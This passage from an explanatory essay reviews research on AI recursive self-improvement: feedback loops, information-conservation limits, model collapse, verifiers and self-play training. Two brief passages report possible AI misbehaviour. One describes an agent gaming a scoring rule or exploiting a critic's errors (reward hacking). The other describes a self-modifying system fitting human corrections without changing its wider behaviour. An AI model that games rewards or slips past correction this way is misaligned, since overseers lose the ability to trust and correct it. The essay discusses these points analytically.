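*Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a simple test of how strong feedback is, which is to change the level of technology and see how the rate of progress responds. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future. He guessed they would double the number of transistors on a chip every 17 months instead of every 18, which would mean weak feedback. One commenter objected that modern chip design relies on simulations that older computers could not have run. Cunningham and colleagues propose a real experiment of this kind, a randomised trial to measure how much more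 productive researchers become with more capable AI.

The existing evidence is less direct. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues consider the upward trend clear but the size of these effects hard to interpret.

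Writing code is only part of research. If it takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.5 times faster. The researcher may also have to wait for experiments. According to an estimate for 2024, OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments, so a shortage of computing power could limit the gains from faster coding.

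Another difficulty is that AI may improve mainly at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in algorithms could then sustain its own acceleration without a similar acceleration in the abilities that matter for most of the economy.

### A reproduction number for AI progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a related condition in the form of a reproduction number:

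R = χa / σ.

Here a measures how strongly AI capability feeds back into research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that feedback that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. The denominator σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if R is below 1, its effect fades.

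More staff or computing power can speed up progress in this model without changing R, so the speed of progress is not evidence of whether gains compound. The delay before an improvement feeds back into research also slows growth, as it does in the nuclear reactor. If R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, an improvement's effect takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers or chips are available.

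Burtsev ran the model with different values of a. Capability rises from 0 towards a limit of 1, with AGI placed at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Half the feedback survives at the start. This fraction rises with capability, but progress also becomes harder.

| Feedback strength a | Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
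| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys and, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ separately, picked the other values to illustrate different types of growth. The results in the table are therefore not forecasts, but they show that feedback too weak to compound can still save many years. With a at 0.5, R stays well below 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than with no feedback.

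With a at 3, R starts at 0.75, rises just above 1, and falls below it again well before AGI. The compounding period is short, but the lead it creates remains. In every run, R eventually falls towards zero because the model has a fixed limit that becomes increasingly hard to approach. A scientific breakthrough could raise that limit and start another period of compounding.

Improvements can also compound across organisations even if they would fade within each one. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 on their own, and an improvement at either one also produces 0.5 of an improvement at the other. The pair then has an R of 1.1. This gives some formal support to Hanson's point about communities of tool builders.

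## What the proofs mean by a closed system

Two laboratories that pass improvements to each other form a closed system when taken together, but each receives outside input from the other. Burtsev draws the system's boundary around a whole system of AI research and development, so human researchers may be inside it. In the proofs about Kolmogorov complexity, the system is usually one program. Even when the boundary is clear, "no external input" can mean several things, and a limit that holds under one meaning may fail under another.

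### Mahoney's exclusion of learning

In a September 2008 message, which Denis quotes in a reply, Mahoney proposed that recursive self-improvement must not use "external information not available at the start". He would therefore not count machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, or economic development.

Mahoney is defining a term here. He gives no evidence that learning systems stop improving, and he asks in his message how one could define the term "in a meaningful way". A theorem about closed systems in his sense therefore doesn't limit a program that learns from the world.

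The message's second criterion is that the agents carrying out the improvement must know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test themselves or their offspring for progress. Mahoney excludes education because teachers and students have different goals, and evolution because it favours competitive fitness while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive. But a process can fail this criterion without receiving outside information. A simulation of evolution on a sealed computer receives no information after it starts, although the simulated animals don't aim at fitness. AlphaZero uses machine learning, which Mahoney's list excludes, but it contains the rules of chess, can determine who has won, and needs nothing else from outside.

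Mahoney had been stricter in June of that year and ruled out selection by any outside test that the agents had not chosen.

The phrase "available at the start" is also ambiguous. A program that has all its training data on its disk when it starts is closed by this wording, even if it then spends a year learning from the data. Ebtekar and colleagues count everything an AI can reach, including connected storage and networks, as part of its "information vantage point". They measure how inaccessible a text is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. A program without a copy of *Hamlet* needs hundreds of thousands of bits to specify the play, even in compressed form, unless it has an internet connection and can use a short download command. For a connected program, a web page that was already online at the start is therefore not new information, though Mahoney would probably have considered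 it external.

### The data-processing inequality

In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Suppose a program computes Z from Y and has no other access to X. It may also make random choices, as long as they are independent of X. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

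For example, someone in another room tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a noisy line, which changes the result one time in ten. Before the report, the program's uncertainty about the toss is 1 bit. Afterwards it is

0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the report carries about 0.53 bits. The program can copy the report a thousand times or analyse it for a century, but its best guess will still be right only 90 per cent of the time. Three reports with independent errors would help. The majority would be right 97.2 per cent of the time, and the reports would carry about 0.86 bits between them. The extra information comes from the two additional reports, not from the processing.

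The inequality limits only information about X, in this case the coin toss. It holds regardless of the program's computing power, so it can't measure what a program gains by deduction. A chess program that finds the best move after a long search gains zero bits, because the rules already determined the move. Finzi and colleagues point out that in this theory, anything that is not random contains no information.

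### Levin's conservation law

Levin's law makes a similar statement about individual strings, without assuming any probabilities. It uses the algorithmic mutual information

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is the number of bits saved by describing x and y together instead of separately. If y is a copy of x, the saving is about K(x). If x and y record unrelated coin tosses, it is almost certainly close to zero.

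Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, states the law in two parts. First, for any algorithm A that produces an output from x,

I(A(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c_A,

where c_A depends on the algorithm but not on x or y. The constant is necessary because the algorithm may itself contain information about y. An algorithm with a stored copy of y, for example, could print it whatever the input was.

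The second part implies that the chance that random bits add more than m bits of information about y, beyond a constant, is at most 2⁻ᵐ. For example, a program that guesses a password by tossing coins has about a one in a million chance of getting the first 20 bits right. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, gives an analogy for such attempts: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

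Apart from these small terms, the program's information about a particular string y can't grow. The complexity of the program's own text still can, by about log n bits over n rewrites, or without limit if the program stores coin tosses. Like the data-processing inequality, the law doesn't account for running time. It also restricts very little if a short program can compute y, since I(x : y) can't exceed K(y) by more than a constant. For example, a short program can compute the best chess moves, so even a program that plays terribly has hardly any information, in this sense, left to gain about them.

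### Which inputs add information

The table applies these measures to things a program might receive after it starts. The second column concerns facts outside the program, such as the result of a coin toss.

| Input | Shannon information about outside facts | Addition to Kolmogorov complexity | Saves time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Yes, if they are not redundant | Whatever the program could not have computed | Often |
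| Random bits | None | About one bit per toss | Sometimes |
| More hardware of a known type | None | A few bits to state the amount | Yes |
| More running time | None | A few bits to state the time | No, but it allows longer computations |
| Human selection | At most log₂ N bits per choice among N versions | At most the same, plus a constant | Often |
| Proof checker | None | A constant | Often |
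| Laboratory test with a yes-or-no result | At most one bit per result | At most about one bit per result | Often |
| Interpreter | None | A constant | Sometimes |
| Simulator | Whatever measurements it contains | Its rules and measurements | Often |

Even observations, the clearest case of external input, don't always add information. A file with a billion digits of π adds almost nothing to a program's Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can compute the digits. The file only saves the work of computing them. A temperature reading, by contrast, may contain information the program could not have computed.

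Whether a closed system may contain a source of random bits matters mainly for tasks with many acceptable answers. Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, gives the example of producing a string that can't be compressed to half its length. No algorithm can do this for every length without input, but "a set of dice does a perfect job". Dice would not help a program find one particular string, such as somebody else's password.

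A system's Kolmogorov complexity can reveal little about its usefulness. McCabe remarked that a billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, though they can do far more. If the machines are identical and their memories are blank, they can all be described by describing one and giving the number one billion, which takes only about 30 bits. Extra memory may determine whether a real computer can finish a calculation, although it adds nothing to Turing's idealised machine, which has an unlimited tape.

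Running time carries almost no information unless someone outside decides when to stop. A person who watches a program for a billion steps and stops it at the best version is selecting among versions, and the choice of step conveys up to 30 bits. Someone who picks the best of eight versions every day conveys at most three bits a day, or 1,095 bits a year. That is very little compared with the size of most programs, but it may be the program's only information about what people want. If the person always picks the fastest version, the choices add no information that the program could not have obtained by timing the versions itself.

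Verifiers differ in the same way. A proof checker is a fairly short program, and any program that contains the rules of proof could write one. A laboratory test can reveal something that no calculation from the program's existing data would show, though most of its results may carry little information. If one compound in a thousand passes, a pass carries about 10 bits, but the average result carries only about 0.011 bits because nearly all results are expected failures. Under Lu's theorem about computability, everything a system consults therefore counts as one of its resources.

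Interpreters and simulators are programs too, so what they add depends on what they contain. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that an interpreter has constant complexity, yet can run programs of any complexity. The additional complexity is in the text of those programs. A flight simulator may also contain measurements, but 200 measured values of 32 bits each contain at most 6,400 bits of information about real aircraft. Running a million simulated flights can show the consequences of these values, but can't by itself show that one of them is wrong.

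### Mathematics and drug discovery

In mathematics, a closed program can have all the information it needs and lack only time. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a short program that lists all possible proofs in order will eventually reach a proof of each one.

Levin argues in *Forbidden Information* that outside input would not help much in settling statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. He proves that if any method, mechanical or not, consistently extended the usual axioms of arithmetic to settle every statement of n bits, the results would contain nearly n bits of information about one specific uncomputable sequence. He then assumes that no physical process can increase the information about such a sequence. If this assumption is right, giving the system outside input would not remove the limit.

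Drug discovery is close to the opposite extreme. Whether a compound is safe and effective depends on facts about human bodies that a program can't derive from axioms. The human genome alone has about three billion letters, or up to six billion bits, and the laws of physics don't determine which letters they are. A program given the genome and the relevant physical laws could in principle predict many chemical reactions by simulating them. But exact simulations are far too slow, so experiments often save time as well as supplying facts. People have to measure some of those facts, such as how many patients will forget to take a pill.

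An example in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* shows how similar calculation and observation can look. A list has n positions, one of which contains a 1, and a program can inspect only the first b of them. On average, it gains

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits

about the position of the 1. With 1,024 positions, the location is worth 10 bits, and inspecting half the list yields 5.5 bits on average. If the list is already in the program's memory, the program had all 10 bits from the start, and the inspection only makes them usable. If the positions stand for 1,024 compounds, only one of which works, each inspection is an experiment and the information comes from outside. The formula is the same in both cases, but only the program with the stored list could have found the answer in isolation.

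Rewriting software is often closer to mathematics than to medicine. A program can test whether a new sorting routine is faster by running it on the computer it already has, but it can't test in this way whether a new method of diagnosis would work on patients it has no data about. A closed program might therefore become much better at programming without becoming much better at medicine.

### Schaul's conditions

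Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that a closed system can improve a great deal. His closed system has no inputs or outputs, but it contains an agent that does, along with whatever trains the agent. An outside observer judges the agent's performance by watching it or testing a copy, but the judgement never goes back into the system. The agent must learn from a substitute for that judgement inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic (a program that scores its answers).

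Schaul calls the process self-improvement if the agent's outputs affect what it later learns from and its performance keeps rising. It is recursive if some outputs become inputs, and "Socratic learning" if the inputs and outputs are both in language. This use of "recursive" is weaker than the usual one, because the agent need not change its own code or become better at producing successors.

He claims that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability under three conditions:

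- **Feedback:** the internal scores must be informative enough to learn from and must stay aligned with the observer's judgement.
- **Coverage:** the agent must keep generating experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the agent must have enough capacity, computing power and time.

His example is a search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The system contains the proof checker Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a store for lemmas (intermediate results). The agent earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. It accumulates lemmas, learns to break problems into parts, and eventually proves the hypothesis.

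Schaul doesn't prove that this would happen. The hypothesis might have no proof from the available axioms, or the shortest proof might be far too long to find. The scoring rule could also reward useless work. If it counts two proofs of the same theorem as different whenever their texts differ, the agent can earn unlimited points by adding unnecessary steps to an easy proof. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, since a checker can verify the answers.

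Schaul says that no current way of training language models provides adequate feedback for language in general. Human preferences are aligned with what people want, but using them means the system is no longer closed. A model trained to imitate those preferences can run inside a closed system, but the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Schaul suggests using many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with rules and a score, and another critic to decide which games are worth playing. An agent might also invent its own games. He leaves open whether any known measure of progress would keep such a process varied and aligned.

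The claim that the three conditions are enough is also stronger than his argument for it. He derives them as necessary conditions from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, and cites large-scale successes as evidence that simple methods work given enough computing power. His argument supports the claim for games and some mathematics, but not for every capability.

If the observer wants a report of coin tosses made in another room, the data-processing inequality implies that an internal critic can recognise the right answer only if the system already contains information about the tosses. Otherwise the feedback condition fails, however much computing power the system has. Schaul's claim is therefore compatible with the conservation laws, but "any desired capability" covers only capabilities for which the system contains, or can compute, reliable feedback.

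Schaul's definition is looser than Mahoney's because the critic is part of the system but doesn't have to be part of the agent. In September 2008, Mahoney also allowed a built-in test, but he required the agents themselves to know the goal and how to compute it. Schaul's agent can improve by following a critic's scores without understanding them, and the critic's goal only approximates the observer's. If one draws the boundary around the agent alone, every score is an external input.

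*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* calls a loop closed to the extent that the same family of models supplies the training examples, the evidence and the evaluation, with no independent signal of what is correct. Self-play in chess is not closed in this sense, because the rules determine the winner regardless of what the current player predicts. Schaul, by contrast, treats self-play as a standard example of self-improvement in a closed system.

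*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) uses "closed loop" for a model that trains only on its own outputs. It proves that the gain per round can't increase if neither the change in the model's predictions nor the change in their entropy grows from one round to the next. It argues that closed loops meet these conditions, and that new outside data can break them and raise the gain again. AlphaZero also generated all its own training games, but the rules determined each result, so this argument doesn't apply to it without further assumptions.

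## Whether the limits apply to learning systems

A language model that trains on its own text has no independent standard of correctness unless someone adds a verifier, whereas AlphaZero had the rules of chess. Experiments and simple mathematics suggest that a model trained this way will get worse, though the outcome depends heavily on what happens to the old data.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in a series of models when each one trains on the output of the one before. The simplest example is a bell curve refitted to its own samples. Each generation draws n values from the current curve. The next curve's mean is the average of those values, and its variance σ² is their average squared distance from that average.

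This makes the curve slightly too narrow, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean. The expected variance is

E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) σ²ₜ.

With 100 values per generation, the variance shrinks by 1 per cent each generation on average, so about 0.004 per cent of it remains after 1,000 generations. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance then stays constant because the variance becomes very large in a few runs, but in a typical run it still falls to about 0.004 per cent of its original value.

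Each generation also shifts the mean by a random amount with variance σ²ₜ/n. Under the first rule these variances add up to the original σ², so the curve shrinks towards a point that is typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

Rare words disappear from text in a similar way. If one word in 10,000 is "heliotrope", a sample of 10,000 words has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. If the word is missing, a model that only counts the words in the sample will never produce it, and neither will models trained only on its output.

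Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the problem with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later model on text the previous one had generated. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

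Model collapse can be slow. *Rate of model collapse in recursive training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2025) shows that a bell curve takes roughly n generations to collapse, where n is the number of samples drawn per generation, and that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. A model that draws a billion samples per generation would barely change over any realistic number of generations.

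### Accumulating data

Shumailov's experiments replaced most or all of the data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead added each generation's output to all the earlier data. They tested small language models, models of molecules and models of faces. Results got steadily worse when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated.

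A bell curve with a known, fixed variance shows why. If each generation replaces the data, the random errors in the mean add up, and their total variance after t generations is tσ²/n. If the data accumulate, generation t adds n new values to a collection that is already t − 1 times as large, so its error moves the mean only 1/t as far. The total variance is then

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

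which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. With 100 values per generation, the typical error in the first mean is a tenth of a standard deviation. After 100 generations of replacement it is a full standard deviation, and after 100 generations of accumulation it is about 0.13. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for linear regression.

Accumulation prevents collapse, but it doesn't produce improvement. The error of 0.13 is larger than the first generation's error of 0.1 from real data alone. Training also takes more computation as the collection grows. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested a version that needs less computation, in which data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing.

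### Why self-imitation is not improvement

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Hector Zenil, Abicumaran Uthamacumaran and Luan Ozelim, separates collapse from the lack of improvement. Suppose a model gives each possible text x the probability Q(x), and a successor R trains on an unlimited amount of the model's output. Standard training minimises the successor's average loss, which is

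E[log 1/R(x)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of the model's output, which doesn't depend on the successor, and D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q. D is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise, so the best successor is an exact copy, which makes the model a fixed point in the sense used for compilers.

With a finite sample of N texts, the successor differs from its parent only by chance. The expected frequency of each text stays the same, but the probability that two randomly chosen texts differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. When N is 1,000, this measure of variety halves in about 693 generations.

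Zenil and his co-authors conclude that training a model to match its own distribution is not an "improvement operator". A random change might help, but the training does not favour helpful changes. The result concerns only the model's outputs, so a smaller network that copies a larger one's probabilities may still count as an improvement because it is faster.

This is narrower than the paper's original claim from January 2026. An earlier version described self-training as an "implosion" of diversity and said training would always need a steady share of fresh real data. It also suggested that symbolic and causal methods escape the limits that the data-processing inequality sets for ordinary training. The current version withdraws both claims.

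To see why the first was too strong, let P be the true distribution and αₜ the share of real data in round t. If each model fits its training mixture exactly, then

Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − αₜ)(Qₜ − P),

so each round removes a fraction αₜ of the remaining discrepancy. The table compares three schedules, starting with round 1.

| Share of real data in round t | Discrepancy after 99 rounds | Eventual discrepancy |
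|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0.6% | None |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1% | None |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 50.5% | 50% |

Under the second schedule, the model still approaches the truth even though the share of real data falls to zero, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit.

However, if the bell curve with fixed variance is fitted to only 100 values per round, sampling errors accumulate under the second schedule faster than the shrinking share of real data can correct them. After 300 rounds, the mean is typically off by about one standard deviation. With a constant 5 per cent of real data, the typical error settles at about a third of a standard deviation. The original warning therefore holds for small samples of fixed size, but not in general.

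### Experiments with simple rules and deployed models

Zenil and colleagues compared three programs for learning which of 11,250 simple rules had produced a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each program started with eight symbols and went through 14 rounds. In each round, the first program added its own next prediction to its evidence, the second learned the true value at a random unknown position, and the third learned the true value at the position it was most uncertain about. The table shows the results for 48 sequences.

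| Evidence added in each round | Correct predictions | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True value at the most uncertain position | 100% | 100% |

All three programs remained consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so the first had no internal sign that it was failing. Zenil and colleagues attribute the difference to an independent verifier, but their verifier supplied correct answers rather than checking proposed ones. The second and third programs received up to 14 bits of external input, about enough to identify one of 11,250 rules. The experiment therefore shows the value of observation more clearly than the value of checking.

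The experiments on deployed language models instead test whether the models behave like Solomonoff's ideal predictor. The researchers tested 26 versions of models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared each model with the Krichevsky-Trofimov code, a simple method that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared so far.

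A predictor that averages over many methods and gives this code a tenth of the weight can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, every model had exceeded that limit on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. On sequences of 256 digits, the three best models levelled off about 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind. Neither model size nor the additional training that turns a basic model into an assistant had a clear effect.

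The figure of 3.32 bits depends on giving the code a weight of a tenth. A predictor that gave it a weight of 1/8,192 could fall 13 bits behind and still meet its guarantee. More importantly, none of the 26 models trained on its own output during the tests. The results are evidence against the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, but they don't measure whether a model can improve itself. A model that approximates it poorly may still be able to improve a lot.

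### Symbolic model synthesis

Zenil and colleagues propose that self-improving systems need "symbolic model synthesis". The system would construct explicit models such as programs, equations or causal diagrams, work out their consequences, and test these against independent evidence. For example, a language model that had seen 2, 4, 6, 8 would continue the list and also propose the rule "add two", whose predictions an observation could contradict.

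In support, they gave several predictors the first 16 symbols of each of the 48 sequences and asked for the next 64. A small neural network trained on those 16 symbols was right 54.4 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. A method that averaged the predictions of all the rules consistent with the symbols was right 74.8 per cent of the time. The gain came from the search for those rules, since no new data came in.

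However, the comparison is uneven because the search had a list of candidate rules that included the correct one, while the network had to learn from 16 symbols with no comparable help. The experiment also gives little support to the preference for short programs that motivates the proposal. Weighting the rules by brevity gave a success rate of 65.4 per cent, lower than weighting them equally.

The definition of symbolic model synthesis is also so broad that it includes any neural network that builds and tests models internally, whatever its design. The paper's subtitle states that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without this ingredient, yet its abstract describes Fable and Astra, recent systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, as already including it. Zenil and colleagues say they would be refuted by a system that keeps making independently confirmed discoveries in changing fields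 while only imitating its own output. But hardly any current proposal for self-improvement relies on imitation alone, since most include some kind of verifier.

### How a verifier changes the result

Suppose a model generates answers with probabilities Q(x), a verifier accepts answer x with probability a(x), and the successor trains only on accepted answers. The best successor is then no longer a copy. Its probabilities are proportional to

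Q(x) a(x).

The successor is better than its parent if the verifier accepts good answers more often than bad ones, and the same as its parent if the verifier accepts all answers equally often.

A verifier can also improve a model's results without further training. If a model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time and makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. With a perfect verifier to pick out a correct answer, the model therefore succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. Training on the accepted answers can then teach the model to answer correctly on the first attempt.

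Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, it accepts 100 correct and 45 wrong ones, so the successor is right about 69 per cent of the time. If the verifier makes its mistakes at random, a second round raises the success rate to about 98 per cent. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the successor has already learned to give only answers that pass, so later rounds leave it at 69 per cent.

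Using a different language model as the verifier may not remove such shared errors. In the digit experiments, models from different families shared some deviations from the ideal, although models from the same family deviated in more similar ways. Zenil and colleagues call this finding exploratory.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies models that verify their own answers. It defines the generation-verification gap as the average quality of a model's answers after the model has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average quality before. If 10 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and 69 per cent of the answers it accepts are correct, the gap is 59 percentage points. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones has a gap of zero, however many answers it generates.

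For mathematics problems, the gap, adjusted for how much room the model had left to improve, grew with the computing power used to train the model. For factual questions, the models had little or no gap, as one would expect, since a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed is unlikely to recognise the correct date among its guesses. When Song and colleagues repeated the process, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied.

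Results from other systems follow a similar pattern. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks sources of feedback from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's own judgement, and finds that demonstrated improvements broadly follow this order. It cites a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which self-revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy. The revisions moved the text towards what the revising model would have written anyway.

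### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can improve without outside feedback, through a mechanism they call "sharpening". The model scores its own answers, for example by the probability it gives to each, and is then trained to produce its highest-scoring answer almost every time. They define a model as sharpened if it gives this answer with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions, where δ and ε are small.

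In the example of a model that is right 10 per cent of the time, the effect of sharpening depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the wrong answers. If 100 wrong answers each have a probability of 0.9 per cent, the correct answer is the most likely one, and sharpening can raise the success rate from 10 per cent to nearly 100. If one wrong answer has a probability of 15 per cent, sharpening makes the model give that answer almost every time, and the success rate falls to nearly zero.

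The model also has to find its best answer before it can learn to give it. An answer with a probability of 10 per cent appears about once in ten attempts, but one with a probability of one in a billion may never appear. Huang and colleagues prove that methods which learn from the model's own samples need more samples when the model's best answers are rarer. They also show that deliberately exploring unusual answers can sometimes avoid the need for these extra samples.

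Sharpening adds no information about the outside world. It saves the model a search, as storing the solution to a puzzle would, but a trained network may also apply what it has learned to questions that weren't in its training data.

### Self-play without outside data

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on problems it generated itself. In *Absolute Zero*, the same model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes short Python programs and turns them into puzzles. The solver tries to find a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the programs to check that the puzzles are valid and the answers correct.

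The proposer earns nothing for a puzzle that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875. This rewards puzzles that are difficult but possible. The system started with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

A seven-billion-parameter model already specialised in code improved its average score on programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although it had practised only on Python puzzles. Larger models gained more, with the combined average rising by 5.7 points for a model with three billion parameters, 10.2 for seven billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

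"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and the interpreter supplied reliable answers. Still, the system is closed if the interpreter counts as part of it, and it improved considerably.

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues described in 2025, trains a model without a reliable verifier. One copy of the model sets mathematics problems for another, and the solver's most common answer is treated as correct. A four-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the problems became harder, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. More rounds would then increasingly train the model on its own mistakes.

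### New abilities or existing ones

A higher test score doesn't show whether a model has gained an ability or has become more reliable at something it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this by comparing models before and after training with automatic checks, counting how many problems each could solve at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with many attempts, often hundreds.

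For example, suppose the original model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving 40 others. Training raises its chance to 90 per cent on 50 of the 60 but lowers it to zero on the other ten. With one attempt at each problem, the original model solves about six and the trained model about 45. With 256 attempts, the original solves all 60 and the trained model only 50. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made the model more likely to use reasoning it already had, and narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

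In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found exceptions. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some that the original model had failed on every attempt. This suggests that longer and more varied training can do more than make existing answers more reliable.

But repeated failure doesn't prove that the original model had no chance of success. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average still has about a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, however small, so in this sense the correct answer was always available. Even so, raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in two is, for practical purposes, a new ability.

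These results also give little evidence about whether the gains compound. Absolute Zero comes closer to compounding gains than most systems because it also trains the proposer, and a better proposer sets more useful problems. But the method that turns rewards into changes to the network stays the same throughout.

### Rewrites that increase capacity

A learning system that can rewrite its own design also risks making changes that improve its present performance but make it worse at learning. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) studies this risk using the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of a learner's capacity. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the learner's possible rules can produce every combination of yes-or-no labels.

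Suppose a learner predicts from a machine's temperature whether it will fail. If the learner's rules all have the form "it will fail above x degrees", the capacity is 1, because no such rule can predict failure for the cooler of two machines but not for the hotter one. If the learner can instead predict failure in any k separate temperature ranges, the capacity is 2k. With 50 ranges, it can fit any record of 100 machines perfectly, even if the failures were random.

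The number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy for any distribution of the data grows roughly in proportion to the capacity. If rewrites keep increasing the capacity, this number can keep growing faster than the data arrive. Suppose the possible rules can fit every labelling of some set of 2n cases. A standard theorem then shows that, for any method of learning from n examples, there is a task that one of the rules solves perfectly but on which the method has at least a one in seven chance of getting at least an eighth of new cases wrong.

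The paper's main result is that guarantees of this type survive self-modification if and only if a single capacity limit applies to every design the system could reach. A finite capacity for each design isn't enough, because capacity could still grow without limit as the system rewrites itself. A system that accepts every rewrite with a higher immediate score can therefore lose all guarantees on a task that was previously learnable. To prevent this, the paper proposes accepting a rewrite only if it improves performance on held-out data by some margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

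*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human feedback. People can correct a system in only a finite number of situations. If its capacity grows without limit, it may be able to fit all of those corrections without changing its behavior in other situations.

A system can still learn well without the guarantee, which covers every possible distribution of data, including ones that no system will ever encounter. Large neural networks can often fit random labels perfectly, yet they predict well on real data, partly because they are biased towards simple patterns. A learner with no overall cap can also keep a weaker guarantee if it penalises complicated rules, so that it adopts one only when the data support it strongly enough. The number of examples it needs then depends on how complicated the correct rule is.

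On an actual computer, capacity can't grow without limit. If every rule has to fit into m bits of memory, there are at most 2ᵐ rules, so the capacity is at most m. But this limit may be too high to help. A learner whose rules can take up ten billion bits (1.25 gigabytes) might need on the order of ten billion examples, or more, before the guarantee gave a useful bound on its accuracy.
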